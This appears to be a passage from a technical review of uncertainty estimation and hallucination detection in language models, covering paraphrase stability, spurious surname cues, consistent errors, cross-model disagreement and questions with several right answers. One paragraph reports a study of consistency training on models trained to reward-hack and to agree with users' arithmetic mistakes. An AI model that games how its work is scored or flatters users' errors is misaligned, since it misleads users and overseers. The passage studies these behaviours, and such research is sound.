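Song, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Inv-Entropy*, offer a mathematical reason to reword questions. They represent an input as a point in space and compare the correct output, f*, with the model's output, f. They then make small random moves in directions that leave f* unchanged, much as a paraphrase leaves the correct answer unchanged. If σ is the size of the moves, they prove that for small σ:

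variance of f / σ² ≈ |∇f|² sin²θ

Here ∇f is the gradient, which points in the direction where f rises fastest, and θ is the angle between the gradients of f and f*. The variance is high if the model responds strongly to changes that should make no difference.

Suppose the correct output is x₁, so changes in x₂ should have no effect. A model that outputs x₁ + 0.5x₂ has a variance of 0.25σ². A model that outputs x₁ + 5 has zero variance but is always wrong by 5. As with pairwise divergence, low variance doesn't show that the model is right. The theorem also assumes smooth functions and tiny input changes, and Song and colleagues accept that it is too simple to model language realistically.

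Song and colleagues' score, Inv-Entropy, compares the similarities among ten questions, the original and nine paraphrases, with the similarities among their answers. One table, Pₓ, holds the similarity of each question to every other, scaled so that each row adds up to 1. A second table, P_y, does the same for the answers. Multiplying P_y by Pₓ gives a probability p for each question given each answer, and the score is the sum of −p ln p over the ten matching pairs. They repeat this with different samples of answers and average the results.

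If all ten questions are equally similar, every entry in Pₓ is 0.1, and so is every entry in the product, whatever the answers are. The score is then always ln 10, or 2.303, so it would be useless for questions that are perfect paraphrases as measured by the embedding. If each question instead has a value of 0.2 for itself and the rest is spread evenly over the other nine, the score is 2.303 when all the answers agree and 3.219 when they are completely unrelated.

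The method therefore needs rewordings that have different embeddings. This may be one reason GAAP, Song and colleagues' procedure for generating more varied questions, improved AUROC over ordinary paraphrasing. Another may be that some of GAAP's rewordings change the question's meaning, for instance by replacing "golfer" with "driver".

With ordinary paraphrases and GPT-3.5, Inv-Entropy had the highest AUROC of the methods compared on all five question sets, from 0.695 on GSM8K to 0.788 on TriviaQA. It beat the best existing method by 0.132 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, but by at most 0.054 on the other four, where the reported uncertainty in each figure was about 0.05 or more.

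### Credence and generation probability

All these methods use the frequency of a model's answers as a guide to its beliefs. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) distinguish a model's credence, the probability it assigns to an answer being correct, from its generation probability, the chance that it produces the answer when sampled. The two are equal only under an assumption the paper calls sampling faithfulness, which most work on sampled answers makes without stating it.

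A model could have a credence of 0.7 that Henry Campbell-Bannerman succeeded Balfour and still name him every time, because that gives it the best chance of being right. Its probability of generating his name would then be 1. Suppose a model always gives the likelier of two answers, and rewording the question lowers its credence in one of them from 0.51 to 0.49. Its probability of generating that answer would fall from 1 to 0. All the variance in its answers would be between paraphrases, although its credence had barely changed.

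Cox and colleagues' average therefore estimates how often a model would give each answer across wordings. It estimates credence only if sampling is faithful. That assumption is needed to interpret the variation as a lack of knowledge, but not to predict the model's behaviour.

Matta and colleagues measured how much confidence changed between paraphrases of simple factual statements. They sampled 16 answers per paraphrase from a 30-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning model, and the share that agreed differed between paraphrases by 0.163 on average. Some of this difference is chance, since two sets of 16 answers would differ by about 0.14 on average even if the true share were 0.5 for both paraphrases. However, in a comparison of six models, the measured difference grew as the number of samples rose from 4 to 16, and chance alone would have made it shrink.

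Methods that asked the model to rate its own answer gave much steadier scores, which changed by about 0.025. But these ratings were nearly always close to certainty, so they had little room to change. They were also poor at identifying mistakes on a separate set of factual questions, with AUROCs of 0.559 and 0.596, compared with 0.825 for the less stable score based on sampling.

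## Spurious correlations that survive rewording

Rewording can expose a shortcut only if it changes the feature the model relies on. A paraphrase can change a sentence's pattern, but it keeps the names. A model that predicts a person's birthplace from their surname can therefore give the same wrong answer to every paraphrase of the question.

### Invented people with telling surnames

In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) built a shortcut of this kind into training data. They invented 20,000 people, each with a first name, a middle name, a surname and six attributes: date of birth, birth city, university, field of study, employer and employer's city. They assigned attribute values to surnames to imitate real patterns, such as the link between surnames ending in "kov" and Russian birthplaces.

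The parameter ρ sets the strength of the link between surname and value. With probability ρ, a person gets the value assigned to their surname. Otherwise, they get a random one of the possible values. The surname carries no information about the value when ρ = 0 and fully determines it when ρ = 1.

The training texts described 10,000 of the people, using 50 templates for each person, and the models were then trained to answer questions about half of those people. The models resembled GPT-2 and had between 11 million and 1.06 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues also trained SmolLM2, an existing 1.7-billion-parameter model, in a similar way.

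To test detection, they took 2,000 people from the training texts and changed their middle names to create strangers who weren't in those texts. They asked the models for the birthplaces of both groups. Without seeing the facts, a detector had to separate answers about known people from answers about strangers.

Three of the detectors used token probabilities: perplexity, which rises with the average surprise per token, and two versions of entropy. A fourth used the model's attention patterns, which govern how it relates tokens to one another. The fifth was a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity. Some detectors worked well at ρ = 0, but they got worse as ρ rose, and most failed at 0.9. At that level, the models mostly gave strangers the city assigned to their surname.

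Suppose there are 200 possible cities and a model uses the surname perfectly. For a stranger, it gives the city associated with the surname a probability of ρ + (1 − ρ)/200 and divides the rest equally among the other 199.

| ρ | Probability of the surname's city | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.005 | 5.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.503 | 3.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.901 | 0.85 |
| 0.99 | 0.990 | 0.11 |

The entropy is zero for a person whose birthplace the model remembers perfectly. As ρ rises, the entropy for strangers falls towards zero too, which makes them harder to tell apart from known people. A perfect detector could still distinguish the 0.85 nats at ρ = 0.9 from zero, but real models remember imperfectly. A strong link also weakens the training incentive to memorise, since memorising a birthplace reduces training loss by an average of 5.30 nats at ρ = 0 but only 0.85 at ρ = 0.9.

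This may also explain what happened when Wang and colleagues trained models to answer "I don't know" to questions about unknown people. They tested models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters on 5,000 known and 5,000 unknown people. As ρ rose, the models answered fewer questions about known people correctly and refused fewer questions about unknown people. Larger models did no better.

In the experiment, every answer about a stranger counts as a hallucination because the stranger doesn't exist. But for a new person drawn from the same population at ρ = 0.9, a guess from the surname would be right about 90% of the time. So the detectors fail to separate memory from inference, which is a different task from separating right answers from wrong ones.

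The model's confident guesses are wrong for people born somewhere other than their surname's city. If the model uses only the surname and ρ = 0.9, it gives such a person's real birthplace a probability of 0.0005, so KL(truth || model) is 7.60 nats. Paraphrasing would not change either number.

### Why generalising makes detection harder

Wang and colleagues also prove a version of this result for a much simpler learner. Its inputs are points on a sphere, each labelled +1 or −1. In one region 99% of the labels are +1, in a second region 99% are −1, and everywhere else the two labels are equally likely. The learner outputs a number for each point, and a detector flags the output as a hallucination if it is too close to zero.

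The learner is kernel regression, which predicts a point's label from the labels of similar training points. Under strong assumptions, very wide neural networks behave the same way. If the learner treats almost no other points as similar, it memorises its training data and outputs nearly zero for new points. Detection is then trivial, but the learner has not generalised.

The main theorem concerns a learner that fits all its training points and still predicts well on new ones. In each of the two regular regions, its output for new points approaches the average label in that region, which is +0.98 or −0.98. A detector with any fixed threshold below 0.98 will let these points through, even though the learner never trained on them.

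An output of 0.98 is also right, since 99% of the new points in that region have the predicted label. So the theorem shows that we can't tell from a learner's confidence whether it remembers a case or is generalising from others, but it gives no reason to think that most of the confident answers are wrong.

### Would rewording have caught it?

Wang and colleagues didn't test a detector based on paraphrases. Their appendix lists the five detectors above and two more: self-consistency, which repeats the same question, and self-confidence, which asks the model to rate its own answer. We can therefore only infer that a surname guess would stay stable under paraphrase, but the inference is well supported. The link between surname and city was present in all 50 templates, so nothing in them tied it to a particular wording. If the guess is stable, pairwise divergence will be near zero even when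 the guess is wrong, because it compares the model's predictions with each other and not with the truth.

Deleting letters, the other kind of rewording in ESI, could damage the surname and so disturb the guess. But it would also damage the name of someone the model remembers, so a change in the output wouldn't show whether the model had been guessing or remembering.

A second experiment used a cue that rewording does change. Wang and colleagues linked one question template to one attribute, profession, and varied the strength of the link. Without the link, perplexity separated known from unknown people almost perfectly, but the separation collapsed as the link grew stronger. In the refusal version, only the questions about unknown people had the link, and models again refused less often as it strengthened. Here a tester could ask the same question with another template and see whether the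 model's behaviour changed.

### Stable errors in existing models

Nobody knows ρ for real training data, so Wang and colleagues used overlap in Wikipedia articles as a proxy. They asked GPT-5, DeepSeek V3, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, repeating each question ten times and taking the most common answer. They then divided the number of Wikipedia articles that mention both the things named in the question and those named in the answer by the number that mention either. If 30 articles mention both and 120 mention at least one, the overlap is 0.25.

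With more overlap, the models rated their answers more highly and repeated them more often. That is not a fault in itself, since a model should know well-documented facts better. The detection results are stronger evidence of a problem. For the two smaller open models, Wang and colleagues could also use detectors based on probabilities and internal activity, and these got steadily worse as overlap rose. In the group with the most overlap, most of them were barely better than guessing. This is weaker evidence than the surname experiment because the groups may differ in other ways, such as subject matter.

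One question was which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Vikram Adve in 2020. The model answered the Association for Computing Machinery, but the right answer is the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. "Computer scientist" has an overlap of 0.0785 with the wrong answer and 0.0099 with the right one. A paraphrase would normally keep her profession, so it would also keep the cue for the wrong answer.

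Errors that persist when a model answers the same question again are common. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) classes an error as consistent if the model repeats the same wrong answer in all of 15 further samples. Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of consistent ones stayed about the same or rose slightly. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 for detecting inconsistent errors and 0.36 to 0.54 for consistent ones. The poor detection of consistent errors follows almost by definition, because semantic entropy measures how much the sampled answers differ in meaning.

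*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) comes closer to a rewording test. Its 53 participants, from a graduate course, wrote their own prompts and collected 50 answers per question. On GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option, graduate-level science questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed in 77% of cases. The majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. On 28% of the questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every participant who tested it.

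Only two or three participants tested a typical question, and they may have shared code. Their prompts probably varied the instructions more than the question itself. Some questions also seem to be ambiguous or to have an incorrect reference answer. Even so, many of these errors clearly persist through some changes in wording.

In *Hallucinations Live in Variance*, Flouro and Chadwick (2026) measured stability under paraphrase directly. Their score, PC@k, is the share of k paraphrases that get the most common answer under greedy decoding. If six of ten paraphrases get the same answer, PC@10 is 0.6. Both authors work for SparseTech, which has a patent pending on its compression research. The paper promotes the company's method, which removes some of a model's parameters in stages and retrains the rest to imitate a more capable model.

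They applied it to Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model. In their main result, average paraphrase consistency rose from 23.8% to 55.9% after they removed about a third of the parameters. When asked for the largest planet, the original model gave answers including Jupiter, Neptune and Saturn, and it gave its most common answer to only two of ten paraphrases. The compressed model wrongly answered the sun to six of the ten, which made it three times as stable by this measure.

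Flouro and Chadwick's other results are less favourable to compression. On 50 school maths problems, consistency rose only from 0.296 to 0.316, and on 50 factual prompts it fell from 0.440 to 0.232. They describe the factual result as a collapse onto stable wrong answers, but a lower score means the answers became less stable. The planet question shows that an error can stay stable under paraphrase, but not how often this happens. Flouro and Chadwick also define hallucination to exclude stable wrong answers, which makes the claim in their title true by definition.

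### Does stability still count once models are trained for it?

Developers can train for stability as well as measure it in a finished model. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should train for it by scoring a model on groups of related inputs instead of one input at a time. They would also keep an ordinary accuracy objective to rule out trivial solutions, such as giving every question the same answer.

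Some methods train models to answer consistently without needing the correct answers. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) trains systems that look up documents before answering, rewarding them when their answers to different paraphrases are similar. In *Flip-Flop Consistency*, Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025) take a model's majority answer across 4 to 15 wordings of a prompt and train the model to give that answer to all of them.

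Across 11 datasets, their method raised agreement between wordings by an average of 11.6 percentage points for a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters. It also raised the F1 score, a measure of accuracy out of 100, by 8.9 points. The gains depended on whether the majority was usually right. The table shows some results for this model and a Llama 3.2 model of the same size.

| Model | Task | Agreement (%) | F1 score |
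|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | StoryCloze: choose a story's ending | 85.2 → 97.3 | 85.4 → 96.3 |
| Qwen2.5 | WSC: decide what a pronoun refers to | 74.3 → 75.2 | 42.4 → 41.7 |
| Qwen2.5 | WiC: decide if a word has the same sense twice | 85.0 → 87.0 | 11.5 → 10.0 |
| Llama 3.2 | WinoGrande: decide what a pronoun refers to | 80.9 → 98.9 | 52.2 → 66.8 |

On WSC and WiC, the Qwen model became slightly more stable and slightly less accurate. Training clearly succeeded on WinoGrande, where the model now gives nearly the same answers on every wording. But it still makes many mistakes there, and nearly all of them are stable, so a stability test would detect almost none of them.

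A model can become more accurate while its stability becomes less informative. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and 8 of the correct answers and 12 of the wrong ones are unstable. A stable answer is then wrong 10% of the time and an unstable one 60% of the time. Suppose training on the majority answer makes every answer stable and corrects 6 of the 12 unstable errors. Accuracy rises to 86%, but a stable answer is now wrong 14% of the time. The AUROC of instability falls from 0.75 to 0.5 because every answer gets the same score.

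Consistency training can also strengthen bad behaviour. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) trained open models to misbehave in known ways, then applied seven consistency methods. Some models learned a spurious correlation from restaurant reviews, where the word "ambiance" was correlated with ratings of 3 or 4, and were tested on data that reversed the link. With the five methods that train a model on its own outputs, the problem shrank in 50% of 173 runs, as often as it would by chance.

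Other models had learned to agree with users' arithmetic mistakes. The same five methods reduced this sycophancy in only 25% of 174 runs, but they reduced reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, in 63% of runs. Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training reinforces behaviour that persists when the input or sampling method changes, and weakens behaviour that doesn't.

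In their control experiment, however, training a model on a single answer of its own, without selecting for consistency, suppressed reward hacking about as well, so agreement may not be what helped. The control did not increase sycophancy, which suggests that selecting for consistency did. In Llama models that had already learned to follow instructions, the average increase in sycophancy almost vanished.

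A stability score from one of these models therefore needs a fresh check against known answers. Testing on rewordings left out of training would help only partly. Hejabi and colleagues found that agreement also rose on prompt formats they had held back. This is good for users, but it means that new wordings may reveal few of the remaining errors.

### Changing the cue itself

A defender of stability tests can reply that the surname problem calls for better edits. If paraphrasing leaves the suspected cue in place, the tester should change the cue. Pres and colleagues distinguish two kinds of test that help here. An invariance test makes a change to the input that should not affect the answer, while an equivariance test makes one that should change the answer in a particular way.

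The Adve question allows an invariance test. Her full name already identifies her, so a tester could delete "computer scientist" without changing the right answer. An ordinary paraphrasing model would probably keep those words, because it is instructed to preserve the question's information. If the deletion moved the tested model's answer away from the Association for Computing Machinery, the profession was probably causing that answer. The test might still miss the problem, since Adve's name also appears with the wrong society more often than with the right one.

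Ding tested invariance to a different cue, the order of the options in multiple-choice questions, which does not change when a question is reworded. When Ding shuffled the options for 48 questions, GPT-4.1's majority answer kept the same content across all the orders on only 56% of them, compared with 35% for the smaller GPT-4.1-mini. Part of the models' apparent confidence in an answer was a preference for certain positions.

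Surnames are harder to test, because changing one changes who the question is about. A tester could instead keep the surname and change the middle name, so that the question is about a stranger. A model that relies on memory should then become less confident, while one that relies on the surname should remain equally confident. Wang and colleagues made such changes to create their strangers, but did not compare the outputs before and after to detect which one a model relied on.

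This test can miss memorization when the surname also predicts the right answer. At ρ = 0.9, most people were born in their surname's city, so a model that has memorized such a person's birthplace might give the right city a probability of 0.99, and still give it 0.90 after the middle name changes. The small drop shows that the surname alone would have been enough to predict the city, but not that the model hadn't memorized the birthplace.

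Another option is to identify the person by date of birth and employer instead of by name, which removes the cue without changing the right answer. But models often can't recall a fact in the reverse of the direction they learned it, so a failure might have nothing to do with the surname. Unlike paraphrasing, all these tests also require someone to suspect the right cue in advance.

### Comparing different models

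A second reply is to compare answers across models instead of across wordings. If two models give different answers to a question with one right answer, at least one is wrong, however stable each is under rewording.

This can work well when models make different mistakes. In *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation*, Wei, Dong and colleagues (2026) had models write six programs for each of a set of easy coding problems and looked at the problems where at least three programs failed. Five or six of the programs behaved in the same wrong way in 31% of these problems for GLM4-9B and 49% for Qwen3-8B. When each model wrote three of the six programs, the figure was 6%. Tan and colleagues found that only 9.6% of Qwen2.5-14B's consistent errors were also consistent errors for Llama 3.1-70B.

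*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a score. The disagreement score is how similar a model's answers are to each other minus how similar they are to other models' answers. A model that always gives the same answer has a self-similarity of 1, so if its average similarity to the other models' answers is 0.3, its disagreement score is 0.7.

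They add this to the usual measure of inconsistency, which is 1 minus the self-similarity. The self-similarity cancels out, leaving 1 minus the similarity to other models, so a model can't lower its total by repeating itself.

They tested five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks, comparing two answers from each model with ten answers from one. The total score had a higher average AUROC on every task, with a gain of 0.15 on HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts. Among the 5% of answers that were most self-consistent, wrong answers had clearly higher disagreement scores than right ones. On SimpleQA, the AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o but only from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

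*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) proposes a version that takes less compute, in which a second model is used only to measure how improbable the first model's answer is under its own predictions, without writing an answer itself.

All these methods become less effective when models make the same mistake. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions. The table covers the questions both models in each pair got wrong, and the chance figure accounts for how often each model picks each wrong option.

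| Compared with GPT-4.1 | Both wrong | Same wrong option | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 (67%) | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 (71%) | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 (50%) | 27% |

The result for Opus is not statistically significant, and faulty questions could explain some of the matches. The overlap is much larger than the 9.6% that Tan and colleagues found, but the two figures measure different things. Ding looked only at questions that both models got wrong, each with just three wrong options. Tan and colleagues used open questions and counted all of one model's consistent errors, including those on questions the other model got right.

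Models are especially likely to share shortcuts like the surname, because these come from patterns in text that many developers use. If most people with a certain kind of surname in public text come from one country, every model trained on that text can learn the link. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), which compares models on programming tasks, concludes that agreement between models is weak evidence of correctness, while disagreement is strong evidence that something needs checking.

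Disagreement between models is a less useful signal when a question has several good answers. Hamidieh and colleagues found their disagreement score least useful on tasks such as summarising news articles, where two models can write quite different summaries that are both right.

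## Questions with several right answers and a known answer distribution

When a question has several right answers, a model can change its answer without making a mistake, and it can keep repeating one right answer without having learned the others. To measure how far a model's predictions are from the truth on such questions, researchers need to know the true probability of each answer. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Tomov and colleagues estimated these probabilities for about 3,000 questions. Uncertainty scores that worked well on questions with a single right answer did little better than guessing on many of these questions.

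They define a model's epistemic uncertainty about a question as KL(truth || model). Li and colleagues call the same divergence, with the two distributions in the opposite order, misleading on its own. The test used only one wording of each question, so a model that matched the true distribution on that wording by luck would be assigned an epistemic uncertainty of zero.

### Counting answers in Wikipedia

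The questions come from two existing sets, MAQA and AmbigQA. Tomov and colleagues added estimated probabilities and named the results MAQA* (468 questions) and AmbigQA* (2,553 questions).

To estimate the probabilities, they had a language model pick the keywords in each question that would locate the fact in a text. They searched English Wikipedia for passages containing those keywords and one of the accepted answers, and a model checked whether each passage supported the fact. One question asks who received the Bharat Ratna, an Indian award, when the government first gave it. A list of a college's notable students mentions both the award and C. Rajagopalachari, but it doesn't show that he was among the first recipients, so it doesn't count.

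For the question "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?", the counts were 31 passages for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen. Dividing by the total of 88 gives probabilities of 0.35, 0.36 and 0.28. The entropy is 1.09 nats, almost the maximum of 1.10 for three answers.

A paraphrase of this question would normally yield the same keywords and therefore the same counts. Because the estimate leaves out wording, it can't show whether Li and colleagues' key assumption holds for replies in real text.

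As a check, they repeated the counts on two large collections of training text, RedPajama and the Pile, with somewhat different search methods. They compared the results by Jensen–Shannon divergence, the average KL divergence of two distributions from their midpoint. The mean divergence was 0.05 to 0.07 for MAQA* and 0.07 to 0.10 for AmbigQA*, depending on the pair of collections.

They call the differences negligible for most questions. But if these figures are in nats, like the paper's entropies, 0.07 is about the divergence between a 69–31 split and a 31–69 split. Most questions had lower values, but a few had much higher ones, so for some questions the collections probably disagree even about which answer is more common.

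### Should a perfect model reproduce these frequencies?

Tomov and colleagues argue that the true probabilities should come from a model's training text, because an ideal model with unlimited data would converge on the distribution of that text. They found that models were closer to the estimated truth on questions with higher counts, but they acknowledge that nobody has shown that language models approach the frequencies in their training text as their data grows.

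Counting passages is also different from counting replies, because writers choose facts to suit their subject, not to answer a question. Elsa's lead over Anna in the *Frozen* example might come from articles about her songs, and it doesn't measure how often people would name her if asked for one princess.

The list of right answers comes from the people who built the question sets, and only the proportions come from Wikipedia. The estimate therefore gives no probability to answers the question sets don't accept as correct, although real text also contains mistakes, which a perfect predictor of text would sometimes reproduce.

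The proportions hardly matter to someone who wants one right answer. A model that always names Elsa serves that person well, but its divergence is large because it never names Anna. The exact size depends on how the divergence is calculated. KL(truth || model) is infinite if the model gives a right answer zero probability, so Tomov and colleagues assign 0.01 to any right answer missing from the model's samples, which makes the divergence about 0.89 nats. Assigning 0.001 instead would make it 1.65. Li and colleagues use the reverse order, KL(model || truth), which gives 0.40.

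### Why entropy works when only one answer is right

When a question has only one right answer, high entropy guarantees some error. Suppose there are two possible answers and the model's entropy is at least 0.5 nats. Neither answer can then have a probability above 0.80, so the divergence is at least −ln 0.80, or 0.22 nats, whichever answer is right.

Low entropy does not guarantee a low divergence on a single question. If the entropy is below 0.5, one answer has a probability of at least 0.80. The divergence is at most 0.22 if that answer is right, but at least −ln 0.20, or 1.61, if it is wrong.

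However, a model with a low average loss can't be confidently wrong often. If its average loss is 0.2 nats and it is this confident on 90% of questions, at most 14% of those confident answers can be wrong, since 0.2/(1.61 × 0.9) ≈ 0.14. Tomov and colleagues prove general versions of both results.

This also limits how common model C's failure can be, since a model that is confidently wrong on every wording has a high loss on all of them. But the limit applies to a set of questions as a whole, so the errors could still all fall on one group, such as people born far from the city their surname suggests.

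### Why it can fail when several answers are right

Suppose a model gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each. Its divergence is zero if both are right and equally common, but 0.693 nats if only one is right. The output is the same in both cases, so no formula that uses only the output can distinguish them.

Tomov and colleagues prove that for any predicted distribution over K answers, one possible true distribution makes the KL divergence zero and another makes it at least ln K. For example, when a model gives two answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is zero if those are the true probabilities and 2.303 nats if only the second answer is right.

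The proof covers every possible true distribution, including unlikely ones. Entropy could still be a useful guide if most questions in a set had one dominant answer, so measuring the practical harm requires experiments.

They tested seven scores on the base and chat versions of three models: Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), Gemma 3 (12 billion) and Qwen2.5 (14 billion). To estimate each model's distribution, they sampled 30 answers per question and grouped them by meaning. The table shows how often the question with the higher score, out of two, also had the higher divergence. Guessing would give 0.5. Each range covers the six models, except in the last row, where it covers two ensembles, one of the three base models and one of the three chat models.

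| Score | TriviaQA | MAQA* | AmbigQA* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Probability of the likeliest answer | 0.69–0.79 | 0.49–0.56 | 0.56–0.64 |
| SAR | 0.73–0.86 | 0.51–0.62 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Iterative prompting: does a wrong answer in the prompt sway the model? | 0.69–0.90 | 0.53–0.60 | 0.56–0.66 |
| Linear probe of internal activity | 0.65–0.75 | 0.57–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |
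| Small neural network on internal activity | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |
| Disagreement between three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

Tomov and colleagues call the results on the ambiguous sets close to random. That describes MAQA* better than AmbigQA*, where one answer often dominates the counts. When they tested only whether semantic entropy could distinguish divergences above 0.41 nats from those below, its AUROC for the base Gemma model was 0.78 on AmbigQA* but 0.54 on MAQA*.

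The choice of text collection made little difference to the main results. For the same model, semantic entropy scored 0.66 on AmbigQA* with Wikipedia counts, 0.65 with RedPajama and 0.60 with the Pile. But errors in the estimated true distribution would make any uncertainty measure look worse, even a perfect one, so noisy counts may partly explain why results were lower than on TriviaQA.

Performance fell steadily as the entropy of the true distribution rose, and on the most ambiguous questions many scores did worse than guessing. Noise can't easily explain this pattern. When the truth is an even split, low entropy goes with error instead of knowledge. A model that gives 0.5 and 0.5 has high entropy and no error, while one that gives 0.99 and 0.01 has low entropy and a divergence of 1.61.

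Semantic entropy's score rose from 0.78 to 0.93 on TriviaQA between the smallest Gemma 3 model (1 billion parameters) and the largest (27 billion), but fell from 0.69 to 0.52 on MAQA*. Tomov and colleagues think that small models often spread their probability over arbitrary answers when they don't know the right ones, so high entropy still goes with ignorance. A larger model's high entropy is more likely to reflect several correct answers.

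Chat models, by contrast, usually gave the same answer in every sample, even when several were right. If such a model also outputs "Elsa" for every paraphrase, it is perfectly stable under rewording, even though it assigns almost no probability to "Anna".

### Does instability still show error?

None of the seven scores involves rewording the question, but one of the proofs has a close counterpart for rewording. That proof is about ensembles, which measure epistemic uncertainty by the mutual information between the answer and the choice of model. The calculation is the same as in ICE, but with models in place of clarifications.

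Suppose one model assigns probability 1 to one answer and another model assigns probability 1 to a different answer. The mutual information is 0.693 nats, the maximum for two answers. But if the true distribution is an even split between those answers, the average of the two models' predictions matches it exactly. Tomov and colleagues conclude that high mutual information doesn't imply high epistemic uncertainty when several answers can be right.

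The next example has one model answering two paraphrases instead of two models. If the true distribution is an even split between two answers, and each paraphrase makes the model certain of a different one, its average over the paraphrases matches the true distribution exactly, even though its answers vary as much as possible. This is a direct problem for Cox and colleagues, who use that average as the model's distribution for the question's meaning.

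Li and colleagues have a good reply, because their formula compares each output with the truth separately instead of averaging the outputs first. A user normally asks a question once and would see a model that is certain of one answer when two are equally good. The table shows how much the two measures differ. To avoid infinite values, the example uses model probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 for the two answers on one paraphrase, and 0.01 and 0.99 on the other. The true distribution is the first argument of the divergence.

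| Truth | Divergence of the average output | Average divergence of the two outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 1.61 |
| 1, 0 | 0.693 | 2.31 |

By Li and colleagues' standard, instability is therefore still evidence of error when a question has several right answers, provided that the truth is the same for every wording. The error may not matter to a user who needs only one right answer and gets one with either wording.

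Having several right answers weakens the opposite inference, from stability to knowledge, even more. A model that gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each on every paraphrase could be perfect, or it could be wrong half the time because only one of them is right. Low average loss limits how often a model can be both confident and far from the true distribution when each question has a single right answer, but when there are several, a stable and confident model may always give the same right answer to a question and still be far from the true distribution on every question.

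### Predicting mistakes and ranking divergence

ESI's AUROC of about 0.76 on AmbigQA doesn't conflict with the poor results on AmbigQA*, because Li and colleagues tested whether ESI predicted wrong answers, not whether it ranked questions by how far the model's answer distribution was from the true one.

The *Frozen* question shows how the two can differ. The true probabilities are 0.67 for Elsa and 0.33 for Anna. Rapunzel is wrong because she is from a different film.

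| Elsa | Anna | Rapunzel | Likeliest answer | KL(truth \|\| model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | right | 0.11 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | right | 0.89 |
| 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.45 | wrong | 0.60 |

A score that perfectly predicted mistakes would be higher for the last row than for the middle row, while one that perfectly tracked divergence would be lower. When a question has only one right answer, predicting mistakes and tracking divergence conflict much less, because a low divergence means a high probability for that answer.

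Mistakes are also harder to predict when a question has several right answers. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, tested six uncertainty scores, including semantic entropy and SAR, on five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They compared each model answer with every accepted answer and kept the best match, so a model needed to match only one. The scores still predicted errors better on unambiguous questions. On ambiguous questions, the error rate was similar whether semantic entropy was high or low.

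This supports Li and colleagues' view that their gains are larger on AmbigQA because other scores treat having several right answers as a lack of knowledge. It doesn't show that ESI avoids this error, because none of the six scores uses rewording.

Telling a predictor which questions were ambiguous improved some scores by more than 10 points on a 100-point measure of how well they pick out answers to reject. But the scores were poor at identifying ambiguous questions. For Llama 3.1 on AmbigQA, their AUROC was at most 0.55, while classifiers trained on the model's internal activity reached 0.73. Staliūnaitė and colleagues also report that about 16% of TriviaQA questions are ambiguous, so the set that Tomov and colleagues treated as having one right answer per question includes some ambiguous questions too.

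One could test the case for rewording directly by paraphrasing the questions in AmbigQA*, computing ESI for each question, and checking whether ESI ranks the questions in the same order as their KL divergence averaged over all the wordings. *ProbabilityBench* (2026), a benchmark with exact ground-truth uncertainty, might provide a more reliable standard than counts from Wikipedia.

### Training separate estimates

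The impossibility proof covers only scores calculated from a model's answer probabilities. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (Mukherjee, Kloft and colleagues, 2026) avoids the impossibility by training two separate parts of a model, one to predict the model's errors and the other to predict ambiguity, measured by disagreement between human annotators or by answer distributions from a corpus. If three of five annotators choose one label and two choose another, the second part is trained to predict 0.67 nats, the entropy of a 60–40 split.

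The two estimates became almost uncorrelated within 10 to 20 passes through the training data, while those from standard methods kept a correlation above 0.7. Mukherjee and colleagues point out that uncorrelated numbers can still be meaningless, so they also checked each estimate against the quantity it was meant to measure. On MAQA*, the ambiguity estimate followed the entropy of the known answer distribution. However, training needs examples with already measured ambiguity, whereas a rewording test needs only the question and the model.

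### An ideally prompted model as the truth

*Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* replaces the unknown truth with the model itself, given the best possible prompt. That prompt is the single added text, s, that minimises the average of KL(truth || model with s) over all inputs. A question's epistemic uncertainty is then the divergence between the model with s and the model without it.

Nobody can find the ideal prompt, because the formula contains the truth and the number of possible prompts is enormous. The paper therefore derives an upper limit on the divergence. A language model turns its final internal state, a list of numbers h, into a score for each token by multiplying it by a fixed table W. If h is the ordinary state and h* is the state under the ideal prompt, then:

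KL(ideal || ordinary) ≤ 2‖W‖ ‖h* − h‖

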